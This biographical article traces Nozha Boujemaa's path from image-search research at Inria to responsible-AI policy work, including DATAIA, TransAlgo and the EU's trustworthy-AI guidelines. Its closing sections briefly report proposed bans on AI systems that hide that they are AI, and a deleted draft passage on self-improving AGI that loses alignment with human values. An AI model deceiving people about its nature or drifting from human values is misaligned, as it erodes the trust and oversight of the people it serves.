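# Nozha Boujemaa: career from image-retrieval research at Inria to responsible-AI posts in industry

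## Education and research on image search, 1985 to 2010

Nozha Boujemaa is a Tunisian-born French computer scientist who researched how to search large collections of images and video. She worked for about twenty years at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics, and has since held responsible-AI posts on European bodies and in companies. She is now a vice-president for AI innovation and trust at the sports retailer Decathlon, according to *Dr. Nozha Boujemaa*, her staff page at aivancity, a French AI school where she sits on the board.

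Boujemaa's career included work in an Inria project-team, a *habilitation à diriger des recherches* and the rank of *directeur de recherche* (research director). A project-team is a small group of scientists with its own head and research programme. The habilitation is a French university qualification above the doctorate. Candidates defend a body of work before a jury, and those who succeed can supervise doctoral students in their own right. Research director is Inria's senior rank. It is a personal grade with two main classes, and its holder need not direct anything.

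### From physics to image analysis

Accounts of Boujemaa's first degree differ. In *Discours ONM*, his speech as head of Inria when she received France's National Order of Merit, Michel Cosnard said she had a master's in computer science from the University of Tunis, where she came top of her year. The dated CV on the aivancity page lists a master's in physical sciences from Tunis El Manar, 1985 to 1987. Physics looks more likely, because Cosnard also said that she came to computing from physics. She had worked on spin echo, the effect behind magnetic resonance imaging, and moved from there to image processing and then to search engines. He admitted that her discretion had made his inquiries difficult, so he may have got the degree wrong.

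Boujemaa took a master's in medical imaging at Paris-Sud University in 1987–88 and spent the following year as a medical imaging intern at General Electric. (She returned to the field thirty years later, at Median Technologies.) From 1989 to 1993 she worked on a doctorate on the fuzzy modelling of uncertainty in image segmentation, under Georges Stamon at Paris 5, now part of Université Paris Cité.

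Segmentation divides an image into regions, such as the different types of tissue in a scan. Where the boundary between regions is blurred, assigning each pixel to exactly one region forces a program to make arbitrary choices. A fuzzy method instead gives each pixel a degree of membership in every region, say 0.7 in one and 0.3 in its neighbour, which preserves the uncertainty for later steps. Boujemaa's habilitation, obtained in 2000 from the University of Versailles Saint-Quentin, extended this idea to search. Its title in English is "On non-exclusive classification in image analysis, with application to visual information retrieval".

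Boujemaa became a lecturer at the University of Tours in 1994. In 1998 she went on secondment to Inria's centre at Rocquencourt, west of Paris, to join Chahab Nastar's project-team, IMEDIA. Nastar left in 2000 to start a company, and Boujemaa took over the team. Inria made her a research director of the second class in 2002 and of the first class in 2009. She ran IMEDIA until 2010, when Cosnard appointed her to direct the Inria centre at Saclay.

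### How a search by image content works

In the 1990s, people usually found a photograph in an archive by searching the words someone had attached to it. Boujemaa and Ferecatu (2001), in *Mining Multimedia Documents by Visual Content*, called such text "often limited, tedious and subjective" as a description of what an image shows. Content-based image retrieval instead uses the pixels to compute a signature for each image, a list of numbers that measure colour, texture or shape. When a user submits an image as a query, the system computes its signature and ranks the images in the collection by the distance between their signatures and the query's, nearest first.

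A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Let the signature be a colour histogram with only three bins, the shares of blue, white and red in the picture. The user offers a photograph of a white boat on a blue sea, with the histogram (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Image A, clouds in a blue sky, has (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Image B, a white boat at sunset, has (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences bin by bin:

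- query to A: 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2
- query to B: 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8

So the clouds come first, though the user wanted boats.

Relevance feedback lets the user correct this. She marks B as right and A as wrong, and the system searches again. A simple rule from text search adds the histogram of the good result to the query and subtracts that of the bad one, which gives a new query of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). A now lies at distance 0.4 and B at 0.2, so the boat (B) ranks above A. The system also re-ranks every picture the user has not yet seen. But the new query only shifts the ranking toward redder pictures, so a red barn under a white sky would move up too. Researchers call this mismatch between measured features and human meaning the semantic gap, and much of IMEDIA's work in the following decade aimed to narrow it with a little help from the user.

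Others had developed relevance feedback for images before Boujemaa led IMEDIA. Thomas Huang's group in the United States published a version for its MARS system in 1997, and Nastar and a colleague published one at Inria in 1999. IMEDIA also had a search engine, Surfimage, by the time she became its leader. *Publications of N. Boujemaa*, a list kept by LAMSADE, a Paris computer science laboratory, includes a paper on Surfimage with Nastar as first author and Boujemaa as second. It also includes a 1999 paper she wrote with Nastar on searching by part of an image without segmenting it first.

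### IKONA

IMEDIA developed the search engine IKONA under Boujemaa. A C++ server computed the image signatures and ran the searches, and a Java client provided the graphical interface. Boujemaa and Ferecatu divided image collections into two kinds. In a specific collection, such as faces or fingerprints, the designer knows the right answers for a sample and can tune a specialised signature to them. In a generic collection, such as stock photographs or the web, nobody has defined right answers, so IKONA used general colour and texture and relied on relevance feedback to determine what the user wanted.

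In 2001 the team was adding two more ways to search. Region queries let the user select part of a picture, and the system ignored the background. Keyword propagation let IKONA suggest weighted keywords for unlabelled pictures that looked similar to those an archivist had labelled. The team's partners then included the broadcaster TF1, France Telecom, Thales and the French police, who wanted help with child abuse images. Gouet-Brunet, a member of the team in those years, later presented results from the TF1 project, which ran from 2001 to 2004. The software picked out the logos of Saab and the newspaper *L'Équipe* in television pictures, with match scores between 54 and 91 per cent.

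IKONA's best-known success is a win at ImagEval, a French benchmark for image search. Cosnard and Boujemaa's Inria page both mention the win, but neither gives a score or names the rivals. The contest was small. *The ImageCLEF Benchmark on Multimodal, Multilingual Visual Images*, from the International Association for Pattern Recognition, introduced it as a "less-known" benchmark with its first official evaluation due in 2006. The win is good evidence that IKONA was competitive in France, but little evidence of how it compared with systems elsewhere.

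Cosnard credited IKONA to the team's work under Boujemaa's direction. The 2001 workshop paper that introduced the system has seven authors, and Boujemaa is listed first because the order is alphabetical. Marin Ferecatu, one of the seven, later wrote a doctoral thesis, completed in 2005, on relevance feedback that combined visual features with keywords. Cosnard also said that Boujemaa's research had made possible the then-current generation of multimedia search tools, but this was award-ceremony praise, and he offered no evidence for it.

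### Searching without an example, grouping with a few hints, spotting copies

The papers described below list a junior colleague first and Boujemaa second or last, a position that in this field usually marks the person who led the group or supervised the work. The publication list on the aivancity page, however, puts Boujemaa first on every paper.

Search by example doesn't work when the user has no example image. A picture editor who wants "a building, some grass, no sky" may have only a mental image. Fauqueur and Boujemaa (2003) let the user build such a query from parts. Their method first divides every image in the collection into regions. According to *Image Retrieval by Range Query Composition of Region Categories*, an Inria paper on the same framework, the software does this by clustering local colour distributions, which yields fairly coarse regions that suit retrieval. A second round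 of clustering groups similar-looking regions from the whole collection into categories, without human labels. A visual thesaurus shows one representative region from each category, and the user clicks on those that should appear in the picture and those that should not.

The system then searches using simple set operations. For each category, it keeps a list of the images that contain it. To answer "grass-like and stone-like, without sky-like", it takes the images common to the first two lists and removes those on the third. The method is fast because it computes no distances at query time. Fauqueur and Boujemaa tried it on 9,995 stock photographs from the Corel collection, and their 2006 journal version added television news supplied by TF1. Both tests demonstrated that a user could reach the target image, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison with other systems. Because the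 categories are purely visual, a patch of blue wall can be grouped with the sky.

The work on clustering addressed the related problem of giving users an overview of an unlabelled collection. Automatic clustering rarely produces the groups a person would choose, and asking users to label images doesn't solve this because they may not know the groups in advance. In a 2005 conference paper, *Active Semi-Supervised Clustering for Image Database Categorization*, Grira, Crucianu and Boujemaa instead asked users only whether two pictures belong together. A yes gives a "must-link" constraint and a no gives a "cannot-link" constraint.

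Their algorithm is fuzzy, like Boujemaa's thesis. Image *i* has a membership u_ik between 0 and 1 in each cluster *k*, and its memberships add up to 1. The algorithm looks for the memberships and cluster centres that make this quantity as small as possible:

J = Σ_k Σ_i (u_ik)² d²(x_i, μ_k) + α · (cost of broken constraints) − β · Σ_k (Σ_i u_ik)²

Here d(x_i, μ_k) is the distance from image *i* to the centre of cluster *k*, so the first term favours compact clusters. The second term grows when two must-link images have memberships in different clusters, or when two cannot-link images have memberships in the same cluster. α sets the weight of the user's constraints relative to visual similarity. The last term favours a few large clusters over many small ones. The algorithm starts with too many clusters, lets them compete and drops those that shrink below a threshold, so the number of clusters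 doesn't have to be specified in advance.

Some constraints helped far more than others, which led to the "active" part of the algorithm. At each iteration, it finds the most spread-out cluster, picks images near its edge and asks the user about three pairs of them, because questions about images in the middle of a compact cluster would waste the user's time.

They tested it on the Iris benchmark, which gives four measurements for each of 150 flowers in three classes, and on 187 photographs of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that geneticists study, in eight categories of 10 to 44 plants each. On Iris, 13 well-chosen pairs out of a possible 11,175 were enough to group 98 per cent of the flowers correctly. With a similar number of constraints, the method did better on both collections than PCKmeans, a rival that also uses pairwise constraints, even though PCKmeans received the correct number of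 classes in advance. Both collections are tiny compared with an image archive, and the researchers said they still had to try larger ones without known answers. Grira, Crucianu and Boujemaa (2008) presented the mature form, active fuzzy constrained clustering, again with tests on a simple benchmark and an image database with known classes.

ViCopT, the team's video copy detector, had a more commercial purpose, which was to tell a broadcaster or archive whether a clip on the internet came from its own holdings, even after somebody had cropped it, re-encoded it or changed its colours. IMEDIA built the system with INA, the French national broadcasting archive. It finds distinctive points in the frames and follows each one through time. According to *Etiquetage du comportement de descripteurs locaux pour une recherche sélective*, the Inria report behind the method, the software then labels each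 point by its movement, so that a search can use, for instance, only the points that stay still. The system does this computationally heavy tracking once, on the archive, and uses a lighter process for a suspect clip. Each point in the clip then counts as a vote for the archive passages it matches.

The hard part of video copy detection is telling copies from videos that only look similar, such as two weather forecasts with the same studio, map and often presenter. Law-To, Gouet-Brunet and colleagues (2007) reported that ViCopT could do this even when the copies' signal had been severely altered. It could also link programmes with the same background, which is useful for sorting an archive. The full journal account followed in 2009. In 2008 IMEDIA entered ViCopT, a second technique and a combination of the two in the first international contest on video copy detection, part of the TRECVID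 evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. Boujemaa sat on the contest's steering committee.

### European projects and conferences

European funding paid for much of this research, and Boujemaa's own role is clearer in these projects. Her Inria page credits her with the scientific coordination of four of them. The largest was MUSCLE, a "network of excellence" in which the European Commission paid 42 laboratories to pool their work on multimedia and machine learning; it supported the 2005 clustering paper. VITALAS was a research project on indexing video and images at large scale. CHORUS did no research itself, but brought together European and national efforts on multimedia search engines and produced a study of the gaps in the field. Its successor, CHORUS+, ran for three years. Boujemaa coordinated these Commission-funded projects from Inria, although the aivancity CV lists the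 work as "Project Coordinator - European Commission", 2003 to 2010, which reads like a job at the Commission.

Boujemaa also helped organize the field's conferences, most of them sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). She co-chaired the ACM workshops on multimedia information retrieval in 2006 and 2007 and was general chair of the 2010 meeting. She was a founding member of that meeting's successor, the International Conference on Multimedia Retrieval, and in 2013 she was a general chair of ACM Multimedia, the field's main conference.

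Her Inria page and Cosnard both credit her with more than 150 papers. The standard computer science bibliography, dblp, lists 79 conference papers through 2012 and 13 journal articles through 2011. Much of the difference may come from French-language meetings and small workshops, which dblp covers unevenly.

### Pl@ntNet

Pl@ntNet, which identifies plants from photographs, is the project from these years that has reached the most people outside the field. Boujemaa jointly led its scientific side with Daniel Barthélémy, a botanist at CIRAD, the French centre for agricultural research in developing countries. Cosnard called IKONA its base technology and described the plan as a kind of Wikipedia of the world's flora that researchers and amateurs would both contribute to.

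Botanists and software engineers shared the early work. Goëau, Bonnet and colleagues (2011) set up a public contest in plant identification, described in *The CLEF 2011 Plant Images Classification Task*. Three of the paper's nine authors, including Boujemaa, belonged to IMEDIA. The team also entered the contest, and Goëau, Joly and colleagues reported on its entry in *Participation of INRIA & Pl@ntNet to ImageCLEF 2011 plant images classification task*. Boujemaa, who was running the Saclay centre by then, was not an author of that paper.

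She continued to publish on plants. In a 2014 paper, she, Asma Rejeb Sfar and the American mathematician Donald Geman presented a system that returns a list of possible species rather than the usual single name, because a single guess is often wrong when hundreds of species have similar leaves. The list, called a confidence set, contains the right species with a stated probability, such as 99 per cent, and the user makes the final choice. It is short for a distinctive leaf and longer for a difficult one, and its average length measures how good the system is.

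To build the lists, the authors arranged all the species in a tree, with similar-looking ones on the same branch, so that each branch was a candidate answer. They trained a score to separate each branch from the other species, then used a probabilistic model to combine the scores and choose a branch. On scanned leaves, the system beat existing methods even at naming a single species. On leaves photographed against a natural background, the authors reported the first useful results, but the user had to mark certain points on the leaf by hand.

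Image search has since moved from signatures that researchers design, like IKONA's, to features that neural networks learn from very large collections, often together with text, so that a typed phrase can find an unlabelled photograph. User correction has lasted better than designed signatures. INA and Inria have developed the visual search engine Snoop together since 2003, according to slides from the Ministère de la Culture. Snoop was to let readers of the digital collections of the French national library (BnF) build their own visual categories as they searched. BnF's press release *Snoop* (2025) announced a demonstration at the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

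Pl@ntNet is still in use as a citizen-science service, and researchers now also use its users' photographs. *Pl@ntNet-300K*, a dataset released in 2021, contains 306,146 of them, from 1,081 species. It also presents the problem that Boujemaa, Rejeb Sfar and Geman had worked on, because some species differ so little that a photograph can justify only a list of possible species. In a March 2026 seminar, *Conformal prediction for plant recognition*, Fermanian (2026) presented newer ways to produce such lists. These methods guarantee how often the list contains the right species. They also address the fact that a few species account for most of Pl@ntNet's pictures and that people often photograph the same plant several times.

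## Directing Inria Saclay and founding DATAIA, 2010 to 2018

In September 2010 Michel Cosnard put Boujemaa in charge of Inria's Saclay centre, one of several regional centres that house its project-teams. Saclay is on a plateau south-west of Paris, where universities, engineering schools and laboratories were about to form a single large university. A centre director finds staff, space and money for the teams, helps set up new ones and deals with nearby universities and companies, while each team's own head runs its research. According to the CV published by aivancity, Boujemaa was also on Inria's national executive committee from 2010 to 2015.

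Before becoming director of Inria Saclay, Boujemaa had run one research team. Cosnard said that going from leading a team to leading a centre was a big step, and a bigger one at Saclay because the centre had so many difficulties. By contrast, Jean-Yves Berthou, who took over the centre in February 2019, had spent nearly 20 years in industry at the electricity company EDF, according to Inria's *Portrait Jean-Yves Berthou*.

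He said she had played a decisive part in the scientific bodies of the foundation that was preparing Université Paris-Saclay, and had so ensured that much larger partners listened to Inria. He also credited her with working hard on the Alan Turing building, on the École Polytechnique campus in Palaiseau. But he had appointed her himself and was praising her in an award speech, and he gave no example of a decision she had changed. He spoke in March 2013, so his account leaves out nearly three years of her term.

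Boujemaa was more modest in her own speech that day. In *Discours* (Ben Hajel-Boujemaa, 2013), she said that she had enjoyed helping to set up the new university and had learned a great deal beyond a researcher's work. She mentioned one concrete project, a joint team that Inria and the atomic energy commission (CEA) were forming with Denis Le Bihan, director of the brain-imaging centre NeuroSpin. Le Bihan's book on medical imaging had helped to draw her away from physics. She also said that her Tunisian postgraduate diploma was in physics, which settles the disagreement over that degree against Cosnard.

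The centre relied heavily on shared arrangements like this. In November 2011 a computer science building opened that housed several Inria Saclay teams and almost all of Université Paris-Sud's computer science laboratory. Many of the teams belonged to both Inria and the laboratory. The university commissioned the building, according to Université Paris-Sud and Inria's *Inauguration du PCRI* (2011), so it can't be credited to Boujemaa, but she had to make such partnerships work. Bertrand Braunschweig succeeded her as director on 1 January 2016.

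### The National Order of Merit

The two speeches come from the ceremony in Paris on 19 March 2013 at which Cosnard presented Boujemaa with the insignia of a Knight of the National Order of Merit, one of France's two main state orders. She had been appointed earlier by a decree in the official journal.

Cosnard said the honour recognised her service to the state, her path as a researcher from Tunisia to a senior post at Inria, and, through her, the women who choose research as a career. He spent far longer on her career than on any single scientific result. The order is the only decoration in her official biographies from these years, which otherwise list posts and board seats.

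### Adviser on big data

While still at Saclay, Boujemaa became founding director of the Digital Society Institute at Université Paris-Saclay, a post that the aivancity CV dates from 2013 to 2016. Neither the CV nor her Inria page describes the institute's research, but judging by its name, it covered society as well as computing, which was a change from her earlier posts.

From 2016 to 2018 she advised Inria's head on data science, focusing on the social and economic impact of AI and big data (data collections too large or varied for ordinary databases). Inria's head is both chairman and CEO, although her English-language page refers to "the Chairman and the CEO" as if they were two people. Antoine Petit, who had briefly run the Saclay centre before her, held both offices for most of that time.

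In practice, the post seems to have mostly involved representing Inria to government and industry. A government inquiry into algorithms consulted her and one other Inria official in 2015–16, and her two main projects of the period, TransAlgo and DATAIA, both have links to it.

She held several outside posts at the same time. From 2015 to 2019 she was an elected board member of the Big Data Value Association, a body of companies and research organisations that worked with the European Commission on data research. She was general chair of the European Big Data Value Forum in Versailles in 2017. She was also an international adviser to one Japan Science and Technology Agency programme, "Advanced Core Technologies for Big Data Integration". The aivancity biography calls this the "national Big Data program", which makes the role sound broader than it was.

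### TransAlgo and the problem of checking an algorithm from outside

In October 2015 France's secretary of state for digital affairs asked an advisory body at the economy ministry how the country should regulate the algorithms that rank, filter and recommend things online. Pavel and Serris (2016) replied the following May in *Modalités de régulation des algorithmes de traitement des contenus*. They argued that the state needed to be able to test algorithms, but proposed no new regulation specific to them.

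In one case, investigators from the DGCCRF, the French consumer protection and anti-fraud office, had difficulty checking a company's online ranking of businesses, which didn't seem to match the reality of the trade. They collected public data on a sample of the businesses, applied the company's advertised criteria and compared the results with the published ranking. They then varied the vaguer criteria and the weight of each, but none of their versions reproduced the ranking.

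The test showed that something was wrong but did not identify the problem. The company replied that it also took account of the age of customers' reviews and calculated scores to 16 decimal places, which made ties almost impossible. The DGCCRF had enough other evidence to take the company to court for misleading commercial practice. But when an investigator can see only the inputs and outputs, a company can always respond by naming another criterion that the test left out.

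Another difficulty is that decisions made by machine learning can be hard to explain. Pavel and Serris compared two ways of deciding on a bank loan. A conventional program adds up points for salary, age, profession and length of employment, and refuses anyone below a threshold, so the bank can tell rejected applicants what counted against them. A learning system derives its rule from data on the bank's past borrowers. If it is a neural network, training gradually adjusts the strengths of a great many internal connections, and no single connection explains a decision.

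Their first recommendation was a scientific platform where researchers, teachers, students and outside experts would develop methods and software for testing algorithms. Its work would cover three tasks:

- finding out which data an algorithm uses and where it sends them
- testing it on a large enough scale to learn what it really does
- measuring the quality of its results

The platform would begin as a publicly funded portal for test tools, led by academics, and companies could volunteer their own software for testing. An earlier draft of the Digital Republic Act had instead provided for a site where citizens would compare their experiences of online platforms, but the Senate removed that provision.

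The Act, which became law on 7 October 2016, obliges online platforms to give consumers fair and clear information about how they rank what they show. Inria then proposed TransAlgo, a collaborative platform along the lines Pavel and Serris had recommended, with Boujemaa as project leader. The ministry had commissioned their report, which led to the platform, but it is less certain whether the government also formally ordered Inria to build it.

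Inria planned five working groups, whose tools the platform would archive. One dealt with ranking and recommendation engines. Another studied how well learning systems withstood bias in data and algorithms, whether others could reproduce their results, and how to explain their decisions. A third worked on data protection and on controlling what happens to data after collection. Inria already had some experience of outside testing from Mobilitics, a project on how smartphone apps access personal data. Boujemaa also sat on the board of the Data Transparency Lab, an international group that Pavel and Serris had suggested as a partner.

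The telecoms company Orange presented TransAlgo as an attempt to have algorithms oversee other algorithms, and quoted Boujemaa as saying, "The subject area of transparency in algorithmic systems is very new". The newness of the field helps to explain why the plans for the platform are easier to document than its products. Its archive depended on the tools people put in it, and in 2016 Pavel and Serris had found few tools for detecting discrimination or measuring robustness, and little use of those that existed.

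There is also little sign that the government came to rely on TransAlgo. In June 2019 the senator Joëlle Garriaud-Maylam asked whether France would create a regulator for algorithms. The government said no that December, in a reply published in the Sénat's *Régulation des algorithmes* (2019). It wanted existing regulators to gain technical skills, and planned a shared service of data scientists to help them. It did not mention TransAlgo. The plan was close to what Pavel and Serris had advised, but it put the expertise inside the state instead of on an academic platform.

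### From performance to accountability

In her image-search papers, Boujemaa had studied how well a system worked, for instance whether it found the right picture or recognised a copied video. TransAlgo focused on whether someone outside could discover what a system had done and why, and on who should answer for it. A loan program, for example, might predict defaults very well but leave a rejected applicant with no explanation and nobody to complain to.

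This question recurs throughout the report on the ethics of machine learning research from CERNA, an ethics commission set up by France's main computing research organisations. Balagué (2017), in *L'éthique des algorithmes en santé*, summarised the report's recommendations, which are for the people who build and train the systems and cover data, autonomy, explanation, decisions, consent and responsibility. Balagué named Boujemaa as one of eight authors, with Laurence Devillers first. Because all eight signed the report together, none of the recommendations can be attributed to Boujemaa alone.

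Several of the recommendations are specific. Researchers should keep records of how a system learned. They should weigh performance against explainability according to how the system will be used, and document the compromise for whoever trains or uses it. If a system is designed to leave a decision to a person, its output must not become the decision by default. Users should be able to switch off a system's learning. Designers should state honestly what they know about the limits of tracing a decision to the source code or the training, and may bear extra responsibility if they publish this late or not at all.

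The advice on discrimination is harder to follow. It made trainers responsible for bias in the data, but acknowledged that the tools for measuring it still had to be developed. It also recommended against storing or reconstructing variables such as ethnicity, sex and age. But checking whether a system treats men and women differently generally requires knowing each person's sex, so a trainer who strictly follows this recommendation will struggle to meet their responsibility for bias.

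By 2018 Boujemaa was taking the same concerns to audiences outside research. In *Human Values-Centric AI, Technological Challenges*, Boujemaa (2018) called data and algorithms "2 sides of the same coin" and pointed to decisions in self-driving cars, health care and public services, where a mistake does far more harm than a wrong picture in search results. Her official biography in Institut DATAIA's *Les experts de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), a note to journalists, still described her work on multimedia search, but its keywords were DATAIA, TransAlgo, big data, data science and responsible AI.

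Boujemaa was interested in how research affects people before 2016. In her 2013 speech, she said she had left physics partly because she wanted research with a direct effect on people. The kind of effect she studied later changed. The search engines were meant to be useful, whereas TransAlgo and the CERNA report dealt with the harm a useful system could do and who was responsible for it.

### DATAIA

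DATAIA began as a bid called I2-DRIVE, short for "Interdisciplinary Institute for Data Research: Intelligence, Values and Ethics". Inria told Pavel and Serris about the bid in spring 2016, just after it was submitted, and they noted that its aims overlapped heavily with those of their proposed testing platform. The funding came from the French National Research Agency's "Instituts Convergences" programme, which supports large institutes that bring several disciplines together on one site to study a problem with social and economic consequences. CentraleSupélec's *Inauguration of the DATAIA convergence institute* reports that the programme selected ten institutes over two calls, on subjects that included climate, health, agriculture and migration.

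The bid succeeded in 2017, and Boujemaa became DATAIA's founding director. Biographies usually call her its founder, but fourteen institutions founded it jointly. The Inria Saclay centre ran the institute, which started with more than 130 researchers and lecturers. Its members included Inria, the CEA, the engineering schools CentraleSupélec and École Polytechnique, and the University of Versailles Saint-Quentin.

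DATAIA's launch event took place on 15 February 2018 in the Alan Turing building, for which Cosnard had praised Boujemaa. UVSQ's *Événement de lancement de l'Institut DATAIA* (2018) announced a day on the institute's aims and on how researchers at the member institutions could apply for project funding. The institute had promised to study data science, AI and society together, which required legal scholars as well as programmers. UVSQ sent Célia Zolynski, from its law laboratory DANTE, as a speaker.

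In April 2018, DATAIA issued a note to journalists that gives a fair idea of the range of its expertise. A week earlier, Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, had delivered his report on AI strategy to the president. The experts listed included Gaël Varoquaux, who led the free machine-learning library scikit-learn, which had over half a million users, and Céline Hudelot, who worked on making AI systems interpretable. Emmanuel Bacry was analysing the French health insurance database, one of the largest collections of health data in the world. These researchers were already working on these subjects when they came to DATAIA, so the list shows the expertise it could draw on rather than research it had funded.

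The aivancity CV dates Boujemaa's time as director of DATAIA from 2017 to 2019, and her place on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018. The institute refocused on Université Paris-Saclay in January 2021 and took charge of the university's AI strategy, according to WAICF's *Institut DATAIA*, an exhibitor's entry for an AI fair in Cannes. Université Paris-Saclay (2021) confirmed two months later that DATAIA had become a full part of the university.

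In May 2024 President Macron named DATAIA's project among nine national "AI clusters" for research and training. Université Paris-Saclay's *The DATAIA Institute receives the AI-Cluster label* gives the total funding for all nine as 360 million euros. The cluster opened officially on 7 April 2025, with Frédéric Pascal as director of the institute (Université Paris-Saclay, 2025). Pascal, a signal-processing specialist at CentraleSupélec, had been on DATAIA's management board under Boujemaa since September 2017.

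## Advising the European Commission, the OECD and the French government, from 2018

In 2018, while still running DATAIA, Boujemaa began to advise international bodies on AI policy. Her most prominent post was on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which the European Commission set up that June. The Commission asked the group to write ethics guidelines for people who develop, deploy or use AI, and to recommend policies and investments to EU institutions and national governments. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who had coordinated the group at the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the guidelines were to be non-binding from the start. She knew the drafting at first hand but also had reason to defend it.

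The Commission chose 52 experts from 28 countries through an open call. *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for a European Parliament event (Metzinger, 2019), gives the breakdown as 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish businessman, chaired the group and had two vice-chairs. Boujemaa chaired the working group on the ethics guidelines, and Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, chaired the one on policy and investment.

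The group had six months to draft the guidelines and three more to finish them. Under its rules, members were to decide by consensus and vote only if that failed. Köszegi, a member who studies labour science at TU Wien, described the discussions as "intense, difficult and at times emotional".

### From the draft to the final guidelines

AI HLEG published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft argued that people would get the full benefit of AI only if they could trust it. Trustworthy AI had to have an "ethical purpose", meaning respect for fundamental rights, the law and ethical principles. It also had to be technically robust, because a well-meant system can still do harm if it works badly. The draft used these two components to derive five principles, ten requirements and a preliminary list of questions for developers.

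More than 500 contributors commented on the draft, and the group published the final text on 8 April 2019. The final version split the first component in two, so that trustworthy AI now had to be lawful, ethical and robust. Smuha traced this change to complaints that the draft had conflated law and ethics. A company might have concluded that obeying the law was voluntary, or that adopting good principles could replace regulation. The group set up a small legal task force to remove passages that could be read this way.

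The ten requirements became seven, mostly because the group merged those that overlapped:

| Final requirement | What it asks for | Requirements in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and supervise the system | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, secure and reliable, with a fallback plan | Robustness; safety |
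| Privacy and data governance | Data are protected, of good quality and open only to legitimate users | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Decisions can be traced and explained, and people know they are dealing with AI | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider society, the environment and future generations | None |
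| Accountability | Someone is responsible, auditors can examine the system and people can seek redress | Accountability |

The only new requirement was societal and environmental well-being, which the draft had discussed under its principles of doing good and doing no harm. The final text dropped "do good" and kept four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, being open about how a system works and what it is for). Smuha listed the principle of doing good among the group's most disputed points.

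Transparency is a useful requirement to follow down to the level of individual questions, because it was also the main concern of TransAlgo. In the final guidelines it covers traceability, explanation and communication. The assessment list in AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* asked whether a traceability mechanism made the system auditable, and then specified what to document. For a bank that trains a loan program on its past borrowers, this would mean recording:

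- how it gathered and selected the borrowers' data, and whether it used personal data
- how it gathered and selected the data for testing the program
- what the program decided, and what it would have decided in other cases, such as for other groups of applicants

With these records, an investigator would have to guess much less than the French consumer protection office did when it tried to reconstruct an online ranking from outside. But the bank fills in the list itself, and it can answer no without penalty when asked whether it plans an external audit.

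The group had planned to adapt the list to four uses of AI in the final version but ran out of time. These uses were medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling by the police. The list instead went through a public trial from June to December 2019, and a revised version appeared in July 2020 as an online self-assessment tool, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

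### Boujemaa's part, and her departure

The December draft lists Boujemaa as a vice-chair. The April text leaves her out of the list of members and names nine others as rapporteurs for the document. A note says that she was vice-chair until 1 February 2019, coordinated the document and contributed to its content. Neither the note nor her later biographies give a reason for her departure. She had started at Median Technologies in January, but none of these documents connects the two events.

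According to the timetable in Metzinger's slides, 1 February was also the deadline for comments on the draft. Smuha listed nine meetings before the guidelines were adopted, six of them before that date. The group discussed a revised draft on 14 February, met again later that month and settled the last points on 18 and 19 March. Boujemaa coordinated the writing of the draft, but the group did most of the revision after she left. The third component and the shorter list of requirements probably date from that revision.

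The guidelines' own word for her role, "coordinated", is more accurate than the descriptions in her biographies. OECD's *Nozha Boujemaa*, a profile on the organisation's AI policy site, says that she "led the development" of the guidelines. That is fair for the draft, since she chaired the working group responsible for it, but it overstates her part in the final text. World Retail Congress' *Nozha Boujemaa* says that she "had co-chaired" the report, which conflates two posts, chair of the working group and vice-chair of the whole AI HLEG.

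### Metzinger and the missing red lines

The best-known criticism of the guidelines came from one of their rapporteurs, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed a list that included autonomous weapons research, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that industry members pushed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the same and named the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

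Some of this softening happened while Boujemaa was still vice-chair. By December the draft's section on these uses was headed "Critical concerns raised by AI", and much of its wording was already cautious. It said people should "ideally" be able to opt out of limited forms of citizen scoring, and that autonomous weapons could lead to an uncontrollable arms race but could also reduce collateral damage. It also said that members disagreed about how serious the concerns were. An earlier section of the same chapter was firmer, stating that governments should never systematically score citizens. Klöver and Fanta don't mention Boujemaa, and it isn't clear which side she took.

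The other big change came after she left. The draft had a subsection on longer-term concerns, covering artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. According to the subsection, such developments might be very unlikely but could do so much harm that they deserved research. A footnote described the risk that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully. Smuha reported that members argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their March meeting, the last before adoption. The final text reduced the subsection to a footnote saying that some members saw these as possible long-term risks and many others thought them unrealistic.

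Industry influence doesn't explain this second change very well. Klöver and Fanta reported that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. That fits Smuha's remark that opinions on the most controversial points, including AGI, often did not follow the divisions between companies, academics and civil society.

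The subsection is also weak evidence of what Boujemaa herself thought about severe risks from AI. She coordinated a draft that openly discussed these risks and asked the public for views, but the draft was a joint document, published "without prejudice to the individual position of its members".

Metzinger objected to the idea of trustworthy AI as well as to particular deletions. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the idea "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that reliable AI would only make a dishonest company better at behaving badly. He also accused industry of "ethics washing", or encouraging debates about ethics to delay or avoid binding law.

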